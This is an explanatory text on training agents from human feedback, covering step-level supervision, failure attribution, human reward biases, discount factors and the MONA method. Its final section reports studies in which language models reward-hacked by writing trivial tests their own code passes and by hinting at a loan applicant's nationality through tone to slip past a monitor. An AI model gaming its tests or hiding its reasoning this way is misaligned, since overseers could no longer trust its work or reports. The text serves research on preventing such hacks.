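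Supervisors can avoid judging causes by scoring only the result. The learning algorithm must then work out which actions matter by comparing many runs. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step goes wrong 2% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the run. About 36% of runs succeed. When a run fails, any particular step has only a 3% chance of having been wrong, so a low score for the run penalises about 48 sound steps along with one or two bad ones. The sound steps also appear in successful runs, whose high scores offset the penalty, but only after many more runs. A supervisor who can judge each step can show the algorithm directly which ones were wrong by scoring them all.

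Two studies of mathematical reasoning compared these approaches and reached different conclusions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used grade-school problems. Marking only the final answers led to about as many correct answers as marking the steps, with much less labelling. But models can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. This was true of 14.0% of the correct answers from the best earlier system, and Uesato and colleagues reduced it to 3.4%. To get the reasoning right, they needed either step marks or a reward model that imitated them. Reward models trained only on final answers imitated step marks fairly well on these easy problems.

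*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. Reward models then picked the solution they rated highest from 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers.

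Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their stronger language model, harder problems and much larger set of step labels. Their main comparison was somewhat biased towards step marking, because they had concentrated the labelling on wrong solutions that looked convincing. But step labels also did better in a smaller experiment in which both reward models learned from the same solutions. Step marking therefore seems worth the extra labour for difficult mathematics. Mathematics is a convenient case, though, because a reader can check each step against the lines above it. To judge whether an agent was right to click a link or edit a file, a reader may need to know what was on the website or how the rest of the software works.

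### Finding the step that ruined the run

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts find the decisive error in each of 184 failed runs. In each run, several language-model agents worked together on a question, for example by browsing websites and reading files. The researchers call a mistake decisive if the run would have succeeded with that mistake corrected and everything after it done correctly. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

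Taken literally, this definition seems to select the first mistake of any kind. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3, corrects itself at step 5 and deletes the wrong file at step 40. Correcting step 3 and everything after it would also prevent the deletion, so the definition would select step 3, even though it had nothing to do with the failure. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake, a judgement the researchers admit can be subtle and sometimes subjective.

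The work took the three experts 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. If an agent had failed to find something online, they had to visit the websites themselves to see whether the information was there. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and sometimes disagreed about these cases, which they discussed until they all agreed. The researchers left out many of the longer runs because annotating them would have been too complex.

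Language models did poorly at the same job. Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the log all at once, one step at a time, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading the whole log identified the responsible agent most often, 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time identified the exact step most often, but only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods scored close to zero. They were more useful across a set of runs, where each correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often.

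Newer models are much better at this. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on the same runs. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the exact step in 46.8% of the short runs and 27.6% of the long ones. GPT-4o's best results had been 16.6% and 8.8% when it didn't have the correct answer to the question.

The critical error in a long run remains hard to find partly because the run contains so many other mistakes. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, or between seven and eight per run, and only one error in each run was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. Some methods choose the step that looks worst. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), for example, chooses the step with the lowest reward, which may be a bad error that the agent soon fixed. TRAJDEBUG therefore checks whether the agent repaired each error and whether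 the error had a lasting effect, then chooses among those that could have caused the failure.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, studied even longer runs. They collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, and had 22 graduate students find the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded the nightly price of the lodging as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not the lodging price. In half of the runs, at least 48 more steps followed the error.

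The table gives the best exact-step accuracy in the 2026 tests, with the runs from 2025 in the first two rows.

| Failed runs | Average number of steps | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, automatically designed teams of agents | 9 | 48.4% |
| Questions, one hand-designed team of agents | 52 | 27.6% |
| Customer service and tool use | 29 | 52.8% |
| Coding | 120 | 24.4% |
| LongRCA Bench, mixed tasks | 156 | 24.1% |

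Accuracy is generally lower on longer runs, but the tasks differ too, so length may not be the only reason. The last row also comes from a different group of researchers, who used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all their methods. On those runs, the best existing method they tested reached 13.2%. Their own method, which checks whether an agent introduced an error itself or was following a faulty instruction from another agent, reached 24.1%.

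People disagree about long runs as well. When two of the students annotated the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, so the final labels are probably more reliable than any one student's. Still, the model's 24.1% looks less poor beside the students' 40.3%. Qi and colleagues report much better agreement, 0.67 for coding and 0.91 for customer service, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their runs were shorter, and they dropped any run on which no two of their three annotators agreed.

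Some of the disagreement may come from the rule that only one step can be decisive. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) let its annotators mark several contributing steps in the same run. They also needed conventions about what counts as an error. In one case they did not mark a failed first attempt because they considered it legitimate exploration. A supervisor who scores steps also has to decide which failed attempts to penalise, since penalising all of them could teach the agent to stop exploring.

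Even an unreliable diagnosis can be useful as advice. When Qi and colleagues turned their diagnoses into guidance and had agents try the same tasks again, success improved by 10.8% on average. Training on these diagnoses would be riskier. An agent may still do the right thing after receiving mistaken advice, but mistakenly giving a sound action a low score makes the agent less likely to take it in later runs.

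## Regular biases in how people hand out reward

A supervisor who has found the right action still has to turn an opinion of it into a score. People do this in regular ways that most learning algorithms aren't designed for. Their scores often violate the assumptions of a standard reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward depends only on the state and the action, refers to what has just happened, and stays the same for a given state and action throughout training.

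### Teaching a virtual robot to bake

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes how 18 people trained Sophie, a robot in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

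Participants could not tell Sophie what to do. They dragged the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1 while Sophie kept working. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was meant to be about that object. The learning algorithm processed these rewards like any others, because the researchers offered the option only to see how people would use it. All but one participant taught Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analyses cover only 13 people.

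On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. The praise Sophie deserved for improving can't explain the whole surplus, because most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, and some participants said they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Participants may also have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

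Participants also rewarded actions that Sophie had not taken yet. Eight of them gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. The algorithm can't use such a hint. If Sophie has just turned to face the shelf and a participant rewards the bowl, it credits the turn and learns nothing about the bowl. Some of the surplus positive rewards may therefore have been hints rather than praise.

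People changed how they taught as Sophie learned. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people lost interest. Participants said they gave more feedback because they had come to realise it was working, even though Sophie didn't respond straight away. However, an algorithm like Sophie's benefits more from early rewards. Many participants also tried the object rewards at first but stopped using them when they seemed to make no difference.

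### A separate button for hints

In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot to suit its teachers. Participants still sent rewards with the left mouse button, but they could now use the right button to point Sophie to an object. If they did so before Sophie's next action, Sophie tried to choose an action involving that object. In a second user study, learning improved significantly on several measures.

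MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 article by the same two researchers, describes further changes. Sophie looked back and forth between objects when it was unsure which to use, and reversed its last action where it could after a negative reward. When participants could also aim rewards at Sophie itself, as encouragement, their positive and negative rewards became more balanced, which suggests that encouragement accounted for part of the original surplus of positive rewards. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, also reports faster learning after the changes.

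The new button let participants send hints in a form that the algorithm could use. Their judgement of baking had not improved, so at least some of the apparent error in their rewards had come from the interface.

### The same step, praised and scolded

People's scores also depend on how well the learner has been doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Online participants watched the dog make three attempts and scored every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats).

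Only the first two attempts differed between groups. On the third, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of that detour.

| What the dog did on its first two attempts | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight across the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
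| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

Tiredness can't explain these results, because all three groups had already scored two attempts when they reached this step. It might be why earlier researchers saw trainers give less feedback as training went on.

The pattern resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. The detour's advantage is positive if the dog usually crosses the green squares, zero if it usually takes the detour, and negative if it usually takes the shortest route.

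The first and last of these have the same signs as the participants' scores, but the middle one doesn't, because participants scored the detour well below 0 when the dog had taken it twice before. They may have been annoyed that it was repeating a mistake they had already marked down. The difference between −18.3 and −10.8 was not statistically significant, and the paper doesn't report how many people took part, so the scores only roughly resemble an advantage.

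### How COACH uses the score

COACH treats each score as an estimate of an advantage and uses it to change the policy directly. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and let π(s, a) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. After a score f, the update is

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is a small step size, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. A positive score moves θ in that direction, and a negative score moves it the opposite way. The agent takes common actions more often and so gets more scores for them, and dividing by π(s, a) compensates for this.

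Suppose that a dog chooses between a path worth 1 and a garden worth 0, and that θ is simply the probability of taking the path, now 0.2. The dog's average return is 0.2, so the path has an advantage of 0.8 and the garden −0.2. With α = 0.01, the two updates are

path: 0.01 · 0.8 · 1 / 0.2 = +0.04

garden: 0.01 · (−0.2) · (−1) / 0.8 = +0.0025

The garden's ∇π is −1 because raising θ makes the garden less likely. The dog takes the path 20% of the time and the garden 80%, so θ rises by 0.01 per choice on average.

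Suppose a generous supervisor adds 0.5 to every score. The path gets 1.3 and the garden gets 0.3, so the updates become +0.065 and −0.00375. Choosing the garden now makes the dog more likely to choose it again, but the average change in θ is still 0.01. A constant positivity bias therefore makes learning more erratic without changing its average direction.

The convergence claim has the same basis. COACH converges to a local optimum (a policy that no small change can improve) if the average score for each action equals its action value under the current policy, minus any amount that is the same for all actions in that state. Both advantages and action values meet this condition.

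The harsh scores for the repeated detour don't necessarily violate the condition. COACH would be unaffected if participants took 18 points off everything that dog did, but it would learn to avoid the detour too strongly if they took the points off the detour alone. The published comparison covers only a single step, so it doesn't show which they did.

A wheeled robot trained with COACH also learned five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined simpler ones. This is weak evidence about ordinary supervisors, because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. The robot also ran a variant of the update above, so the convergence proof doesn't directly apply to it.

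### Reward as a message

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) notes that psychologists have often assumed people learn from a reward someone gives them in the same way they learn from any other pleasant result. On this view, a child who gets a sticker for using the toilet does it again to get more stickers. But the sticker could also be a message that using the toilet was right, and a child who takes it that way has no reason to collect stickers.

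*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment to find out which of these a teacher has in mind. Thirty-nine people watched virtual dogs move around a yard of nine tiles. The dogs had to learn to walk along a path to the house and stay out of the garden. Each participant saw all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog, and scored them from −1 (a shock) to +1 (treats).

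The experiment used a six-step round trip along part of the path and back through the garden. A dog that wants as much reward as possible will repeat the trip if the scores for its steps add up to more than zero, so a teacher who offers rewards as incentives should avoid a positive total. A teacher who only wants to mark each step as right or wrong doesn't need to consider the total. The trip's total score averaged +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a total above zero.

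Of the 39 participants, 35 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. This makes it less likely that participants thought dogs care only about the next reward, in which case the total wouldn't matter. However, people who answer correctly when asked about a sequence may not think about sequences while they score single steps.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer 2019 paper by the same researchers, tested whether the wording of the scale mattered. One group of 40 people could give only physical feedback, such as shocks, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 could give only praise or scolding. In both groups, about nine in ten gave scores that a reward-seeking dog could exploit. People seem to use even shocks and biscuits as messages. *Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, similarly found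 that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but takes nothing from the recipient to work as well as one that takes something away.

The 2019 paper also put the two kinds of learner in front of real teachers. In three experiments with 180 people each, participants trained one of six learning programs, which appeared as dogs or as a four-year-old boy. Four of the programs tried to maximise the feedback. The other two treated it as evidence about the behaviour the teacher had in mind. They started with a list of possible target behaviours and updated the probability of each:

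P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) · P(feedback | target)

These two programs treated ten praises for the same step only as stronger evidence that the step was right, while the other four counted them as worth ten times as much as one.

All six programs learned to stay on the path. Participants also reliably taught the two message-reading programs to go to the destination, but they often failed with the reward-maximising ones, which kept collecting praise along the way. A simulated teacher taught all six to do both by giving a large reward for arriving and punishing steps backwards or into the garden, so the task was not too hard for the reward-maximising programs.

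The participants could see that the reward-maximising programs were not finishing, yet they did not lower their rewards for steps along the path any more than other participants did. This seems to conflict with the kitchen study, where people did adapt to the learner. The difference may be that people can easily stop using a button that does nothing, but to fix the dog's behaviour they have to work out that their own praise is causing it.

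### Scores that drift and supervisors who disagree

The dog-training experiments also measured how people's scores change over time. In one, 37 people trained a single dog for eight simulated days. Unknown to them, the dog improved on a preset schedule. They judged its ability accurately, and their rewards for correct steps fell slowly as it improved. By the last day, the round trip earned +0.67 instead of +1.20.

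In a version with seven days of perfect performance, the total fell to +0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. Rewards for correct steps along the path dropped by about 0.05 a day but were still around 0.43 on the twelfth day. Ho and colleagues suggest that some teachers were trying to wean the dog off rewards.

This drift can mislead a reward model that pools scores from throughout training. Suppose a supervisor gave a mediocre step 0.5 on the second day, when the dog could do little, and a correct step 0.43 on the twelfth. The model would rate the mediocre step higher. Comparisons avoid this problem if the supervisor sees both steps at the same time, because they are then equally generous to both.

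Supervisors also differ from one another. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in the first experiment by how they scored. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 scored the tile the dog walked onto, so they rewarded any step on the path, even one leading away from the house. Most of those 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their scores. The other eight fitted neither pattern. The group sizes depend on the method of grouping. The 2015 paper used a different measure of similarity for the same 39 people and found groups of 17, 17 and 5.

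In language-model work, people usually judge finished transcripts, but they can disagree just as much. The students in LongRCA, for example, disagreed about which step had caused a run to fail.

### What more scores can and cannot fix

Whether disagreement matters depends on where it comes from. Write each score as

score = right value + bias + noise

Noise is random error, such as dragging the mouse too far, and averaging many scores tends to cancel it out. Bias is the error that remains in the average however many scores there are.

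Suppose a dog walks along the path away from the house. The 15 people who score moves give it −0.5, and the 16 who score tiles give it +0.5. The average is about 0.02, a score that nobody in either group gave, so a reward model trained on all of their scores would treat walking away from the house as harmless. Adding ten thousand more people in the same proportions would not change the average.

Agreement rates can't separate noise from bias. Two supervisors who each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of their answers. A majority vote among many such people would almost always be right. But two supervisors who share a false belief about the question will always agree on the wrong answer. The 36 people who scored the round trip above zero also agreed with each other, so measuring agreement would not have revealed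 their bias.

A designer can learn more by having each person score the same behaviour twice. If one person's two scores differ, the difference is noise or drift. If each person is consistent but people differ from each other, they are probably applying different standards, and it may be better to model them separately than to average their scores. Neither comparison reveals a bias that everyone shares. To detect one, the designer needs evidence other than scores, such as whether the dog ends up in the house.

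The participants who scored dogs showed no positivity bias, with an average score of −0.03, perhaps because they saw every possible move once and had to respond to each. Where the bias does exist, its effect depends on the algorithm. It cancels out in comparisons and in COACH's average update, as long as it is the same for every action in a state. In an algorithm that adds up rewards over time, it can make the agent prefer a longer run to a finished task.

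### Is it bias or misread teaching?

The dog-training and COACH researchers would not call most of these patterns biases. In their view, people teach sensibly, and the algorithm relies on wrong assumptions about what their feedback means. A supervisor can praise a mediocre step to show a poor learner that it is improving and, once the learner has improved, scold the same step to show that it should aim higher. Smaller rewards for a skill the learner already has leave the supervisor free to attend to other things.

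The experiments largely support this view. The same kind of teaching failed with reward-maximising programs but succeeded with programs that treated it as a message. Sophie learned better once its teachers could give hints separately from rewards. The researchers did not have to train the people in either case.

But to interpret these messages, a designer has to know what each supervisor means by them. The 16 people who rewarded any step on the path meant something different from the 15 who rewarded only correct moves, so a program that treats all praise as "this was the right move" will misinterpret the first group. General encouragement is even harder to interpret, since it may be unrelated to the action. The evidence also comes mostly from short sessions with simple simulated learners. People who compare two chatbot answers may not think of themselves as teaching anyone, so their choices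 may not contain messages of this kind.

Reading the messages correctly also doesn't fix a supervisor's false beliefs. If the supervisor wrongly thinks the delivery robot's floor is dry, a robot that interprets the message perfectly will still take the short route.

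## How far ahead the agent should add up human scores

People's scores contain systematic biases, and how much harm these do depends on the discount factor γ that the designer chooses. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score and relies entirely on the supervisor to consider later consequences. With γ near 1, the agent looks ahead itself and tries to maximise the total of its future scores, so a small systematic error counts again at every step.

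This error matters when the agent can choose how long a run lasts. If all runs had the same length, the error would raise the value of every option equally and would not affect which one the agent chooses.

### A loop that pays more than the goal

Suppose a robot stands five steps from its destination. Its trainer gives +1 for each step forwards, including the last, and −0.5 for each step back. Arriving ends the run. These scores look sensible, since they praise progress and discourage retreat. But a step forwards and a step back add up to +0.5 and leave the robot where it started, so it can repeat them for ever. Walking to the goal is worth

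1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴

and going back and forth is worth

1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²)

The last column of the table shows the value of walking to the goal if reaching it sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the run.

| γ | Walk to the goal, run ends | Go back and forth for ever | Walk to the goal, task restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 2.89 | 10 |
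| 0.99 | 4.90 | 25.4 | 100 |

When arriving ends the run, the loop earns more than the walk once γ is above about 0.94. A robot that plans well goes wrong at an even lower γ, because it can collect the praise for four steps and then start looping. One step short of the goal, finishing earns 1. Stepping back, stepping forwards again and then finishing earns −0.5 + γ + γ², which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.82. The robot then faces the same choice again, so it never arrives. At γ = 1 the loop's total score is infinite, so no finite score for arriving could match it.

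Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of actions whose scores add up to more than zero. Designers of hand-written rewards had already met such loops. For example, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in circles. An agent that gets a score for each of many steps can fall into such a loop, but a chatbot that gets a single score per answer can't, because its run ends after one action.

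A trainer could prevent the loop by giving only negative scores, so that every extra step lowers the robot's total. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every way of ending the run is a good one. Suppose each step scores −1, γ is 1, the goal is five steps away, and a pit that also ends the run is two steps away. Falling into the pit totals −2 and walking to the goal totals −5, so the robot heads for the pit.

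### Forty-two trainers and a robot looking for water

Researchers who trained agents on human scores had mostly used low discount factors, although nobody had pointed out the pattern. The discount factor, γ, is rarely below 0.9 when rewards are hand-written. Cobot used 0.7, the kitchen robot Sophie 0.75 and TAMER 0, and three other projects used 0.75 or 0.9. A project on controlling a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of an immediate one. The original papers did not report some of these values, so Knox and Stone had to ask other researchers for them.

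They first tested the effect of γ with reward models from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents in Mountain Car. They kept each model fixed and trained new agents on it with different discount factors. At γ = 1, the agents failed to get out of the valley within the 400-step limit on all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 they failed on 18. Yet on every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many agents drove well at first and got worse as they learned to maximise the scores. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circles.

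The trainers in this test had originally taught agents that considered only the next score when choosing actions, and they might have scored a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to train agents that already used the discount factor under test. A robot had to find water in a grid of 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 steps. Trainers had one key for +1 and one for −1. Training stopped after the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, seven to ten for each of five discount factors.

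The agent used an algorithm called VI-TAMER. One part, TAMER, learned to predict the trainer's scores, and another part, value iteration, planned with those predictions. Value iteration stores a value V for each square and repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) ← the largest value of R(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a

Here R(s, a) is the predicted human score and s′ is the square that action a leads to. The software updated all 30 squares about 40 times per step, so the robot acted almost optimally given the scores it had received so far. Any failure therefore came from what it was trying to maximise rather than from poor planning.

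Success fell steadily as γ rose. Significantly fewer agents reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant. The scores of 35 of the 42 trainers (83%) contained at least one positive circuit. (The longer article's summary gives 86.6%, which doesn't match this count.) Two-thirds of the trainers gave more praise than criticism, but half of those who gave mostly criticism also created a positive circuit.

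Some trainers seem to have adapted. At γ = 0.99 and 1, most gave more criticism than praise, and a trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. As γ rose, it took less praise, relative to criticism, to stop the robot from reaching the water at all. The worst robots were getting the most praise, which would puzzle an observer who didn't know about positive circuits.

### Letting the task restart

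In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the water sent the robot back to the start. The agent counted scores given after a restart as part of the same run, so reaching the water no longer ended the praise it could receive. After exclusions, 107 trainers remained.

The discount factor now made little difference, as long as it was below 1. The share of agents that reached the water all five times was highest at γ = 0.99, but not significantly higher than at lower values. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time a far-sighted agent had learned successfully from live human scores.

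They also tested whether far-sighted agents learned more than a fixed route, using only agents that had already mastered the task. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the water from all ten squares off the best route. This result is less conclusive than the next one, because far-sighted agents may have visited more of those squares during training. The researchers then blocked the best route near the water. Nine of the 19 agents found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A myopic agent learns only which step its trainer would praise on each square, so it has learned no alternative when that step becomes impossible.

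A planner can update every square in a grid of 30, but most real tasks are too large for that. Knox and Stone therefore tried a planner that simulated routes of up to 40 steps from the robot's current square and updated only the squares along them. Even with restarts, the robot took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 when the planner updated every square.

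This failure probably also happened because human scores tend to be positive. Every square started with a value of 0, and praise raised the values of squares near the robot. Unexplored squares then had lower values than familiar ones, so the robot stayed where it was, and the trainer had no chance to praise steps close to the water. Starting all squares with a higher value would encourage exploration, but the trainer would then have to watch the robot ignore feedback while it explored.

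In a last experiment, the researchers added a pit closer to the start than the water, and used γ = 0.99 throughout. Full planning with restarts again did best. But when reaching the water or the pit ended the run, significantly more agents reached the water ten times with the limited planner than with the full one. Knox and Stone suspect this was because the limited planner was worse at finding positive circuits. If so, improving an agent's planning without changing its scores may make the agent less useful.

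They recommend myopic agents for practical use and see far-sighted ones as the better goal for research. Restarting is also somewhat artificial when the job has a natural end, because the designer has to make the agent learn as if another round always followed, even if the owner wants the task done only once.

### Scores that cannot create a paying loop

Some rewards can guide an agent without giving it a reason to loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to a task to speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

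F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the potentials cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

This holds if the run ends in a state whose potential is 0, or if it goes on forever with γ below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. The total then depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains the same amount and the policy that was best before is still best.

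For the robot, let the potential be minus the number of steps left, which is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the first step forwards earns 0.99 · (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back again earns 0.99 · (−5) + 4 = −0.95. The discounted rewards add up to exactly 5 whether the robot walks to the goal or loops for ever. If it also gets a reward for arriving, however small, it will go to the goal.

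Without that separate reward, potential-based scores would make every policy equally good for a far-sighted agent. They can help an agent reach a goal that something else defines, but in pure direct supervision the trainer's scores are the only reward, so they must also define the goal.

People's scores don't fit the formula. To fit it at γ = 1, a trainer has to take back exactly as much for undoing a step as they gave for making it. The robot's trainer gave 1 and took back only 0.5, and most people who trained virtual dogs gave a positive total for a round trip that achieved nothing. People also score the same step differently depending on what the learner did before, whereas F depends only on the states before and after the step. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, apart from simple rescaling of the original rewards, any added reward that doesn't fit the formula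 can make the agent learn a worse policy in some environments.

The formula also explains why restarting the task helps. Suppose a generous trainer adds the same amount c to every score. Giving every state the potential −c / (1 − γ) produces this constant, so the addition does no harm in a task that never ends. If the run does end, the final state must have a potential of 0, and the formula gives c / (1 − γ) for the last step instead of c. This larger score makes up for the praise the agent loses by finishing. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 it is 50, so a trainer whose key is worth +1 would have to press it fifty times when the robot arrived.

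### One step at a time, on approval that looks ahead

The simplest way to rule out loops is to keep γ at 0 and have the supervisor account for future consequences in each score, as TAMER's trainers did. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a different purpose, to stop agents from learning plans for reward hacking that the supervisor cannot detect. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

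MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The supervisor's approval replaces the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would add up:

chosen action = the action a with the largest r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, meaning the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the supervisor thinks each step is a good idea when the agent takes it.

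MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high return. For example, a burglar might disable an alarm in the first step and steal in the second. If training credits the first step with the proceeds of the second, the burglar learns to disable alarms. Under MONA, the first step earns only the supervisor's score for disabling the alarm. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by misleading the supervisor about the current step.

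Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to solve it. Another model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the program was mainly the share of the first model's tests that it passed.

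Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that its own program could easily pass. When one problem asked for a program to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, each with the same already sorted list. Its program then returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less of the reward used in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers at first, because Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems for training to show any improvement.

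In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only its summary. A monitor penalised references to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

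With ordinary training, the model scored above this limit without triggering the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English applicant with the same finances more doubtfully, then picked up on the difference in its second step. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. MONA's score stayed near 0.4 and did not change with the switch.

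An accident in one experiment suggests that the monitor was not what caused the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers had reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded references to nationality. The model still avoided mentioning nationality openly and hinted at it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees this happen. Each box earns +1, so an agent can gain more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers based the approval on how much each state was worth to a policy that behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that the researchers' released data for neural-network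 agents show reward hacking in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none with MONA. Agents trained with MONA did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

MONA also trained an agent to stop blocking the camera when it had always done so before training, so the method can also remove a hack the agent has already learned. But the researchers had designed all three environments to contain a multi-step hack. In a fourth, where two agents bid against each other in auctions, ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers expected, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

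MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer, and a chatbot could still flatter a user in one reply. The designer has to make each step small enough for the supervisor to judge it well, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small that would be for a very capable agent.

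### The cost of relying on the supervisor's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent learns the best policy if the approval equals the true value of what follows under optimal behaviour. They also prove that if the approval equals the true value of letting an imperfect expert take over after the next action, the agent does at least as well as that expert. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert, provided the supervisor correctly predicts how things would turn out.

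The supervisor who wrongly thinks the delivery robot's floor is dry doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the robot chooses a route in one step, and the box arrives or breaks in a later one. MONA then trains the robot to take the short route, because the supervisor approves of it. Every broken box lowers the reward of the later step, but that loss doesn't count against the choice of route. Ordinary reinforcement learning would count it, so after enough deliveries the robot would switch to the long route. MONA leaves out this correction on purpose, because the same mechanism lets an agent discover hacks.

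MONA also misses good plans that no person would think of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. A supervisor would have given it little approval, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, a move that nobody understands might be brilliant or a reward hack, and the supervisor may be unable to tell which.

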